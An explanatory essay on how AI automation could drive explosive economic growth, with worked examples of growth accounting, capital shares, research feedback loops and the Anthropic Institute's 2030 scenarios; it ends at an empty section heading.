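Growth accounting uses the capital share, which changes quickly when capital can replace labour everywhere. In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of 100, workers produce 60 a year and machines 40. From then on, any new machine can do any worker's job. A is 1, people save 40 percent of their income, machines lose 10 percent of their value a year, and neither workers nor machines ever improve.

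| Year | GDP | GDP growth | Capital growth | Capital share at start of year | TFP growth, actual share | TFP growth, share kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 36% | 90% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 183 | 34% | 62% | 56% | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 244 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 0 | 13% |
| 5 | 426 | 32% | 39% | 81% | 0 | 16% |
| 10 | 1,634 | 30% | 32% | 95% | 0 | 18% |
| Long run | | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0 | 18% |

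In year 2, capital grows by 62 percent and has a share of 56 percent, so it contributes all 34 points of growth. An accountant who still used a capital share of 40 percent would credit capital with 25 points and report the other 10 as TFP. In the long run, they would measure TFP growth of 18 percent a year, even though actual TFP had not risen.

Official statisticians would mostly avoid this error because they update income shares every year. Forecasters are at greater risk because they often carry today's share forward. Someone who believed in the TFP boom would expect growth to continue after a fall in saving, since better technology raises output whether or not anyone invests. In this economy, though, a fall in saving to 10 percent would end growth in the long run.

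Workers in the example earn 60 in year 10, the same as at the start, but that is now less than 4 percent of GDP.

The capital share does not have to approach one, though. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this literature, describe an economy in which machines build machines without help but consumer goods still need workers. If capital's share of income in the consumer goods sector stays at 0.4, then 30 percent annual growth in machines raises consumption by 12 percent a year, while labour's share in that sector stays at 0.6. The survey treats this as an edge case because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 in consumer goods. Still, it is a reason for caution about the economist William Nordhaus's suggestion to watch the capital share for signs of a takeoff.

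### When the machines also improve

If A rises, growth itself speeds up. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add technical progress at a rate g to the AK model and get:

growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Each improvement in A raises output directly, which is the g term. It also shortens the time every later machine takes to produce output equal to its cost, which raises s × A. Suppose A starts at 1 and improves by 2 percent a year, with saving and depreciation as before. Growth is 32 percent at first, 41 percent after ten years and 72 percent after thirty-five, when A has doubled.

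A growth accountant would record 2 points of TFP growth in each of those years and attribute the rest to capital. TFP would look like a small, steady contributor, even though growth accelerates only because A rises. The split between capital and TFP is an even worse guide to causes here than in an ordinary economy.

Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. A "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by some date, can occur in their models when machines also take over research.

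### How much automation is enough

In an example from the same paper, tasks are complements, and each year machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do. The automated share approaches 100 percent, yet growth settles at 2 percent a year and capital's share of income at about one third. People move into the few remaining tasks, which stay expensive.

This outcome depends on slow automation. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues report that if the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year is large enough relative to investment, the capital share goes to one and the economy behaves like the AK model, even though people never run out of tasks. In their equations, automation raises the effectiveness of labour at a rate equal to the automation rate divided by (1 − elasticity), while capital can support long-run growth of at most s × A − δ. The threshold is the automation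 rate at which these two are equal. In the invented economy, where capital can support 30 percent growth and the elasticity is 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent of the remaining tasks each year. A rate of 23 percent, enough to automate nine tenths of human tasks within a decade, would put the economy just above it. Machines would then be the scarce input, and growth would settle at 30 percent however many more tasks AI could do.

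According to Trammell and Korinek, past that line there are too few machines for all the tasks that machines can do, so some people go on doing those tasks alongside them. Because the two are then interchangeable, a worker can earn no more than a machine costs for the same work.

The survey adds a reason to expect full automation eventually, even if robots never get cheaper. As long as a robot that can do any job is possible at some price, rising wages will in time make it worth buying, though the argument doesn't establish when.

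### From capital in general to computing power

Neither work distinguishes computers from other machines or explains when AI becomes able to do a given task. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy also treats AI as a kind of capital built by reinvesting output, but he adds a feedback loop that operated for most of history, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because an economy can always turn extra output into extra AI workers. Explosive growth in his account therefore comes from ideas as well as accumulation, and a growth accountant would record more of it as TFP than in a pure AK economy.

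*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that explosive growth does not depend on ideas. Models in which AI can replace people in most or all tasks tend to produce it even with constant returns to scale and delays in investment. They estimate that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if an AI system could do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invested at least a fifth of its output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* calls this review and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

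In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, as Cunningham summarises it, tasks differ in how much computation they need, and AI can do every task below a limit that rises exponentially. Computing power in leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. The model treats tasks as complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's work. If the limit passes the hardest human task after twenty years, output grows by about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, although everyone still has a job. If some tasks are always too hard for AI, growth does not explode.

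If automation takes five years instead of twenty, output doubles every four years, which is growth of 19 percent. This is almost the same rate as in the twenty-year case, as the AK equation predicts. Once machines can do everything, growth depends on saving and on how fast machines pay for themselves, not on the speed of the transition. The fall in wages is less certain. Trammell and Korinek point out that several versions of the model fit the same historical data but imply different wages after full automation.

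*GATE* (2025), by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, goes furthest in treating computing power as something people must pay for. Investment buys chips, research makes hardware and software more efficient, and the resulting computing power trains AI systems that take over tasks. Building data centres or factories quickly costs extra. Cunningham reports growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 under the model's default settings, and says 20 percent is possible once AI has taken over 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth can therefore begin long before full automation, as machines multiply and people concentrate on the remaining work.

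The model's forecast depends heavily on investment, which a hypothetical planner who knows what AI will be worth chooses for the whole economy. According to Cunningham, the planner's best choice for 2025 was about $25 trillion, around a fifth of world output, and spending on computing may stay above 10 percent of world GDP. The $25 trillion is about 65 times what the five big American technology firms invested that year. Either investors have been far too cautious or the model overstates the benefit of more computing. A forecast that uses the default settings assumes that investors have been too cautious.

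### Moll and Imas's objection

Moll and Imas accept the algebra. They show that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking numbers can produce an explosion. Their objection is to the timing, since they think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would need five things to be true together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
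- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of what the economy makes.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, which is why they call their baseline of 4 to 5 percent massive. A tenfold increase over the same period would take 16.6 percent a year, and 30 percent growth would make people 51 times as rich. This exercise guards well against careless forecasts, but our sense of what income is plausible comes from economies that always needed workers, so it is weak evidence about an economy that doesn't.

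The five conditions are related, because AI capable enough to automate most work would also do research and attract investment. The chance that all five hold is therefore much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If each had an even chance, for example, that product would be about 3 percent.

Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise, MacAskill pays him $10,000. Measuring from the previous peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting, and a clause excludes AI systems from the population. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill if he thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and for Moll if he thinks it is below that.

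Debate has done little to bring the two camps together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely world growth was to exceed 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median AI expert said 25 percent both before and after hearing the other side. The median among superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments and still did not converge. The article attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people relying on their initial beliefs.

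### How fast, and what people would buy

Automation across the economy would have to be far faster than it has ever been to produce AK growth. The invented economy reaches AK growth only if machines take over 21 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, more than ten times Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate for US private business.

Besiroglu replies in Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?* that growth has jumped before. It rose after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries show that an economy can reorganise at that pace, but they were adopting machines and methods that already worked elsewhere. Copying software is even easier, but robots have to be made in factories, which take time to build. A better reply is that fast growth doesn't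 require full automation, since *GATE* finds growth of 12 percent a year with only 40 percent of tasks automated.

The second assumption is about demand. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for. *May Your Job Be Messy*, which reports the economist Luis Garicano's views, gives the example of chess, which people still play and watch although computers beat every grandmaster. If spending shifts towards such work, that work becomes a weak link.

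Trammell and Korinek partly agree. They cite Korinek's conjecture that people will stay in demand for childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI. But they argue that humans have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them can also do any new tasks people invent. This argument works for messy jobs but not for relational ones, where customers want a person even if a machine could provide the same service.

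Relational spending can slow growth because GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by spending. Suppose machine-made output grows by 30 percent a year and human services do not grow at all. GDP then grows by 4.5 percent only if 85 percent of spending goes to human services. Investment counts as spending too, so an economy that puts 40 percent of GDP into machines built by machines grows by at least 12 percent even if households buy only human services. To reach Moll and Imas's baseline, saving would also have to fall.

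The same assumption requires that scarce physical inputs not limit growth. To the concern that they would, Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not clearly rising. If land and other resources kept a constant 5 percent share, output could not grow in proportion to machines, but its growth would settle at 20 times TFP growth. With TFP growing by 1 percent a year, output would grow by 20 percent a year, and growth accounting would attribute 19 points of that to capital.

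They also note that the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. That leaves a lot of room at today's growth rates, but if energy use grew by 30 percent a year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 32 years. Resource limits therefore look unlikely to prevent explosive growth in the next 10 to 15 years, though they could end it later.

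### Who invests, what breaks and what has to improve

In the AK model, the owners of machines can buy all the output, either to consume or as new machines, so it doesn't lack buyers as long as they want more of one or the other. This answers an objection from the writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, who argues that mass-market production must decline once most people lose their wages, because the workers are also the customers.

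A more serious question is whether they would invest enough. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on capital income save more than wage earners do, so a falling labour share could raise saving, but that retirees own much of the capital and tend to spend it. Their strongest argument is that if A keeps rising, the return on saving rises too, and saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless people lose interest in future consumption ever more quickly as they get richer.

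This argument depends on a rising A and on households responding to the reward for saving. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in which growth depends on how saving responds. Growth is 11.7 percent a year when 21.7 percent of output is saved and 2.2 percent when 12.2 percent is saved. Ordinary differences in saving can therefore determine whether the economy resembles the one Moll and Imas describe or the one they argue against, and nobody has observed how people save when machines do all the work.

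The explosive-growth models leave out damage from cyberattacks, but the AK equation suggests how large the effect might be. A single attack that destroyed 10 percent of all machines would set an economy growing by 30 percent a year back by about five months. Repeated attacks act like extra depreciation, and they would have to destroy a fifth of the capital stock every year to cut growth from 30 to 10 percent. These estimates are only partly reassuring, because the equation treats all machines as interchangeable. Jones and Tonetti's result on failures in essential tasks implies that an attack on electricity or payments can stop work everywhere, and fear of such an attack could slow automation.

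Supporters of explosive growth have most reason to reject the fifth assumption, explosive progress from automated research. In the AK model, growth of 30 percent needs no progress at all, and the doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes no progress beyond full automation. Moll and Imas are right that research matters if machines pay for themselves slowly. With an A of one third and 5 percent depreciation, even an economy saving 40 percent of its output would grow by only 8 percent a year, and faster growth would require better technology.

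Supporters also reply that explosive growth may require only limited automation of research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research, is enough. Whether the five assumptions must all hold therefore depends on A, and estimates of its value in an automated economy still come from tables that describe an economy run by people.

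## When AI does the research: growth that appears as TFP

Machines that build machines can produce very fast growth without any new technology. AI could also speed up growth by doing research, since better technology brings more research, which brings better technology. At least part of this added growth would appear in the growth accounts as TFP. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how much research effort AI adds and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

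### The idea production equation

Economists describe research with an equation for the stock of ideas, meaning everything people know about how to produce things:

growth of ideas = ν × (research input)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

Research input covers researchers and their equipment, and ν is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if research teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. If β were zero, doubling research would permanently double the growth rate. If β is positive, a one-time increase in research speeds up growth temporarily, then growth returns to its old rate with TFP at a higher level.

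Charles Jones built this assumption into a growth model in 1995. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the economy but its long-run rate depends on how fast research input grows:

long-run growth of ideas = λ × growth of research input ÷ β

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, set λ at 1. They take β from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and others, which put it at 3.1 when TFP is the measure of ideas. With these values, US research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year. Each time TFP doubles, it takes 8.6 times as much research effort to sustain the same growth rate.

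Human researchers can't multiply that quickly. AI researchers might, because better ideas can make them cheaper to run.

### One loop that fades and one that accelerates

In a hypothetical example, a lab has a fixed stock of chips, and AI systems do all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes a year, and λ is 1.

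If β is 1.5, that doubling makes further progress 2.8 times as hard, while the workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes longer. If β is 0.75, further progress is only 1.7 times as hard, so the doubled workforce completes the next doubling sooner.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Months it takes if β = 1.5 | Months it takes if β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 | 17 | 10 |
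| 3rd | 8 | 24 | 8.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 34 | 7.1 |
| 5th | 32 | 48 | 6.0 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 272 | 2.5 |
| All ten | | 75 years | 5.2 years |

In the right-hand column, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years. Real software would hit a limit first. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) identify three main influences on such an explosion: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research, and the distance to that limit.

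The general condition is:

loop strength = λ × (percent rise in research input for each 1 percent rise in ideas) ÷ β

The loop accelerates if its strength is above 1 and fades if its strength is below 1. In the example, a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds 1 percent to the workforce, so the strengths are 0.67 and 1.33.

Feedback of this kind is not new, since better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI differs because it could take over more of the work, so each advance speeds up a growing share of research. It also warns that limited computing power for experiments and limited training data could hold progress back. If the lab's research depends equally on AI researchers and on computing for experiments, and its chips are fixed, twice as many AI researchers raise research input by only 41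 percent. The strength of the accelerating loop drops from 1.33 to 0.67, and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

### Several weak loops can add up to a strong one

A lab with fixed chips is a narrow case, because AI can also help design chips and a richer economy can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. They call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

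When the same AI workforce improves both software and chip design, the strengths of the two feedback loops add. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the chip design loop 0.4, each would fade by itself. But a 1 percent larger AI workforce eventually makes software 0.7 percent better and, once factories have made the new chips, chips 0.4 percent better. Together these improvements support a workforce 1.1 percent larger, so the combined loop accelerates.

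In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors assume that AI does all software research and automates 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. This result holds despite bottlenecks only if automation is fast enough.

The data provide little evidence on whether the real loops have a strength above 1, the level needed to sustain acceleration. Bloom's β of 3.1 covers the whole economy and would give the lab's loop a strength of only 0.32, but software might be much easier to improve than the average technology. The research group Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.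 These are judgements, although they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who also helped develop the network model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two unfinished tasks, which are estimating the acceleration condition for a model with economic feedback and measuring the returns to research when the economy is not growing steadily. The second may be harder, because past research effort grew by a few percent a year and nobody has seen what happens when it grows tenfold in a short time. If λ were 0.5 for such a jump, a hundred times as many researchers would achieve only as much as ten times as many would at a λ of 1.

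### A much smaller effect from the same kind of equation

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the network model and the Anthropic Institute's paper, yet the Institute's paper finds that faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. In the paper's model, research gets about 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024, and that share rises slowly with or without AI. AI therefore raises the research budget only by the same percentage as it raises GDP.

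A lasting 1 percent rise in the research budget eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent and TFP by 0.21 percent. The 0.35 is 1 divided by 2.86, which is the sum of 1.86 and 1. The 1.86 reflects ideas becoming harder to find, converted to the model's units. The 1 is added because researchers' wages rise with productivity, so a given budget hires fewer of them.

In the extreme scenario, research input is 32 percent above its path without AI by 2030. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but the stock is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030, because research input rises late in the period and only speeds up growth that is slow to begin with. For example, 5 percent more research input lifts TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year.

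Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that new ideas in their model make people more productive but don't improve AI, so the loop in the invented lab cannot start. Any gains from AI improving itself are instead "hard-coded" into the assumed savings on each task, which rise from 36 percent in mid-2026 to 55 percent in 2030 in the extreme scenario. Physical tasks also hold research back in the model, which has no rapid progress in robotics and stops in 2030. For these reasons, they call the innovation effects "likely a lower bound" and say the model cannot produce the explosion in the network paper.

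The equation itself does not keep the number small. The next table applies it to three immediate, sustained increases in research input.

| Research input | Extra ideas after 1 year | After 4 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times | 0.5% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 2 times | 1.6% | 5.8% | 27% |
| 10 times | 13% | 39% | 124% |

A tenfold increase would have a very large effect within four years, even if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom's estimate implies. So most of the gap between the two papers comes from their different assumptions about how much research AI does.

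Letting machines do the research also strengthens the economic loop. If the machines' cost didn't rise with wages, the 2.86 would lose its extra 1, and the loop strength would be 1 ÷ 1.86, or 0.54, still below 1. The 1.86 is the labour share of 0.6 times 3.1, so it shrinks as machines take over ordinary work. At the 45 percent labour share that the extreme scenario reaches in 2030, the strength would be about 0.7, and it would exceed 1 if the share fell below 32 percent.

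### Where the accounts record the gain

Statisticians record research spending as investment, so the return a lab earns on it counts as a contribution from capital. If rival labs learn its methods for free, their extra output appears as TFP.

The same division applies when AI does the research. Bontadini and colleagues classify the computers that train a model, along with a lab's own software and data, as capital deepening in the sector that makes intangible assets. Only what the sector gets without paying, such as open-source code, shared data and other firms' discoveries, counts as its TFP. If a lab automated its research by running a million AI researchers on new chips, the change would therefore appear largely as more capital. The lab's TFP would rise only if the researchers produced more value than they cost and statisticians measured the lab's output separately from its costs.

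No official series isolates AI use. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures it implicitly, through the software that firms use in production. The closest substitute is the detailed data on three software-producing industries in *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026).

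| US nonfarm business | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| TFP growth, % a year | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Software producers' share of value added | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Software producers' TFP growth, % a year | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Contribution of their TFP, points | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Contribution of software capital in all industries, points | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Software producers' TFP contributed about 0.2 points to a 0.5-point pickup, hence the figure of more than 40 percent. With software capital included, software accounts for about half of all growth in output per hour since 2017. More than a third of software capital's contribution comes from the software industries' own use of it, as we would expect if software increasingly helps to make software.

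These figures are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the pickup in them probably comes from software in general. In 2022, American companies spent $33 billion of their own money on AI research and about eight times as much on software research, and they could report the same project under both headings. The three industries also include newspaper publishers and data storage firms.

The gains had also not spread far. Corrado, Bontadini and colleagues (2025) show in *AI as Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that finance, retail and manufacturing each lowered US TFP growth between 2018 and 2023, though they were among the six sectors that adopted the most AI software. Unrecorded reorganisation costs could explain part of this, as could software price indexes that attribute customers' gains to software makers.

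A sector's small size also limits how much its TFP growth can add directly to economic growth. At a weight of 6.3 percent, software producers would need TFP growth of about 270 percent a year to lift economic growth from 2 to 19 percent on their own. If their TFP grows more slowly than that, reaching 19 percent also requires gains in the rest of the economy, where firms use the better software or copy the ideas behind it.

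### Research or ordinary work?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both expect much of AI's benefit to come from faster research. Ege Erdil, lead author of *GATE*, and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. According to the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, one of their arguments is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20 percent of growth in labour productivity.

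That share depends on what counts as research's contribution. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the stock of ideas accounts for all growth in output per worker before AI, since capital only keeps pace with it. Growth accounting counts only the return that owners of research capital earn as that capital's contribution. The benefits to everyone else go into TFP, along with much that is unrelated to research. The historical argument is therefore less decisive than it looks.

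Erdil and Barnett's other argument is stronger. Most of a researcher's job requires more than pure reasoning, including taking initiative, working with images and other media, and keeping track of a long project. They conclude that AI able to do all of that could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total. By the Anthropic Institute's figures, cognitive occupations earn about 37 percent of GDP, while research spending is about 3.5 percent. Saving a given fraction of the cost of cognitive work is therefore worth roughly ten times as much at first as saving the same fraction of research spending.

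Other models give similar results. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it on its own. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, weak links hold growth back even though both research and production are automated. Aghion and colleagues describe how AI could even slow growth. If some steps of innovation still need people, and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an inventor's customers, firms may stop paying for those steps.

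The case for research depends on whether there is a strong feedback loop, and the evidence for one so far comes from modeling. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. But AI progress does not raise GDP until better models reach firms.

Suppose AI does part of research at no cost, labs move the savings to the remaining work, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. By the weak-link formula, research input then rises fourfold if AI takes over tasks that make up half of research costs. For a tenfold increase, those tasks must make up 68 percent of costs, or 80 percent at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Barnett would expect AI that capable to be transforming office work as well. But labs have unusual reasons to automate software research first, because it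 needs no robots, its results can be tested quickly on computers, and its staff are among the most expensive in the world. The dispute is largely about whether AI takes over most of research several years before it takes over most office work, or at about the same time.

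## What a takeoff would look like in the statistics, and what they show now

Whether AI takes over research before office work or at the same time, a takeoff would eventually change GDP, income shares and employment. The Anthropic Institute's working paper shows how by forecasting output, capital, jobs and income shares for the same date. In its model, faster research adds little growth by 2030, so nearly all of the extra output comes from AI doing ordinary work.

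### The extreme scenario as a growth account

Korinek and colleagues measure each scenario against an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work (the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) by the start of 2030. GDP is then 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, the capital stock is 56.3 percent higher, and TFP, on the paper's own measure, is 13.4 percent higher. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 54.8 percent, and unemployment rises from 3.8 to 11.9 percent.

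Percentage gains this large can't simply be added, so growth accountants use log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new level to the old. GDP's gain of 32.4 percent is 28.1 log points, and capital's gain is 44.7 log points. Employment falls from 96.2 to 88.1 percent of the labour force, a loss of 8.8 log points. The next table splits the GDP gain twice, once with the average of the 2024 and 2030 income shares and once with the 2024 shares.

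| Log points | Average shares | 2024 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on capital | 47.4% | 40% |
| Weight on labour | 52.6% | 60% |
| Contribution of capital | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Contribution of labour | −4.6 | −5.3 |
| TFP (the remainder) | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| GDP gain | 28.1 | 28.1 |

With average shares, capital accounts for three quarters of the gain and TFP for about two fifths, while lost jobs subtract a sixth. With the 2024 shares, the TFP gain is a third larger, although both columns describe the same economy. The 2024 weight on capital is too low by 0.074, and capital outgrew labour by 53.5 log points, which adds 0.074 × 53.5 = 4.0 log points to TFP. A forecaster who kept using the 40 percent share would therefore attribute to TFP some growth that came from capital.

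The paper's 13.4 percent, or 12.6 log points, lies between the two results because Korinek and colleagues calculate it differently, as the fall in production costs that AI would bring if wages and the return on capital stayed on their no-AI path.

Wages and the return on capital can be used to check the TFP figure, because in a competitive economy TFP growth equals their growth weighted by income shares. The average wage in the scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, and the return on capital before depreciation is about 16 percent higher. Weighted by average shares, these gains total about 12 log points, close to the 11.5 in the table. But fewer people have jobs, so total labour income rises by only 0.5 percent, and almost all of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

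AI is the only difference between the two paths, so it causes all 28.1 log points of the gain. Measuring its effect by TFP alone would miss about three fifths of that. The size of the gain also depends on how readily savers supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its return. If it rose by only 1 percent, the same AI would raise GDP by 21.3 percent. If savers supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, it would raise GDP by 43.3 percent, so forecasters who agree about AI can still differ by a factor of two about growth.

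### The other two scenarios

The modest and substantial scenarios use the same equations with smaller inputs.

| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
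| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Capital share of income | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Capital's contribution (log points) | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Labour's contribution (log points) | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| TFP's contribution (log points) | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.5 |

(The last three rows use average income shares and may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

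A formula like Acemoglu's gives the TFP gain. In the substantial scenario, the gain is roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is the labour share and 0.45 is the 57 percent productivity gain expressed in logs. In the modest scenario, it is 0.7 percent, about what Acemoglu expects over a whole decade.

Capital contributes more than TFP in all three scenarios. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the saving is small, and firms need more capital to do the work. Forecasters who expect AI to appear mainly in TFP would therefore focus on the smaller part of the gain, even in the modest scenario.

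Growth of 15.4 percent would double GDP every 4.5 years, so even the extreme scenario falls just short of Christiano's slow takeoff, which requires a doubling within four years. Its growth rate is about half of what Davidson calls explosive. However, growth is still speeding up when the scenario ends, and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

The Institute doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion web page, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Several asked for a clearer warning that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres. That demand is now AI's most visible effect on GDP, so strong GDP growth in 2026 isn't evidence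 for any of the three scenarios.

### How soon the statistics would tell

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios in mid-2026 with the same assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it. They say almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. Their equations imply the following growth rates for TFP.

| Year | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
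| 2027 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 2028 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 2029 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

Official US TFP growth averaged 1.63 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, when computers spread through American firms. Until 2029, the substantial scenario would look like a repeat of those years. The modest scenario would be impossible to detect, because revisions to the accounts alone can move TFP growth by more than 0.2 percentage points.

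The extreme scenario would stand out much earlier. Measured TFP can grow by 2.7 percent in a year when the economy recovers from a recession, so the 2027 figure alone would be weak evidence of a takeoff. But growth of 4.9 percent the year after would be very hard to explain without AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes annual TFP after the year ends, so the 2028 figure would come out in 2029. By then the economy in the scenario would be growing several times faster than it does today.

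### Nordhaus's six tests

Economists looked for signs of a takeoff before the current boom. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests and applied them to US data. He defined the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

The tests come from a model in which labour and information capital, such as computers and software, produce all output. If the two are good substitutes, firms shift towards information capital as it gets cheaper, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent. Growth accelerates because information capital can then produce more of itself. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth rises beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

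| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, and impossible to tell from 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
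| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a growing part of all capital | Growing, mostly through software and research | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from information technology | No broad acceleration of TFP in other industries | Negative |

The last test is for improvements in computers and software that deflators have missed. These improvements would appear as TFP growth in the industries that use those products, and Nordhaus found no broad rise of that kind.

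Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The four negative or ambiguous results support that conclusion for the years up to 2014, but his dates for the other two are much weaker evidence. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. He estimated when that would happen by extending the recent trend in a straight line, but a takeoff would bend the trend. In the extreme scenario, capital's share rises by 14.8 percentage points, nearly all of it between mid-2026 and 2030. That is about nine times Nordhaus's pace, and at that speed the share would reach 80 percent about six years later.

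### Stanford's tracker

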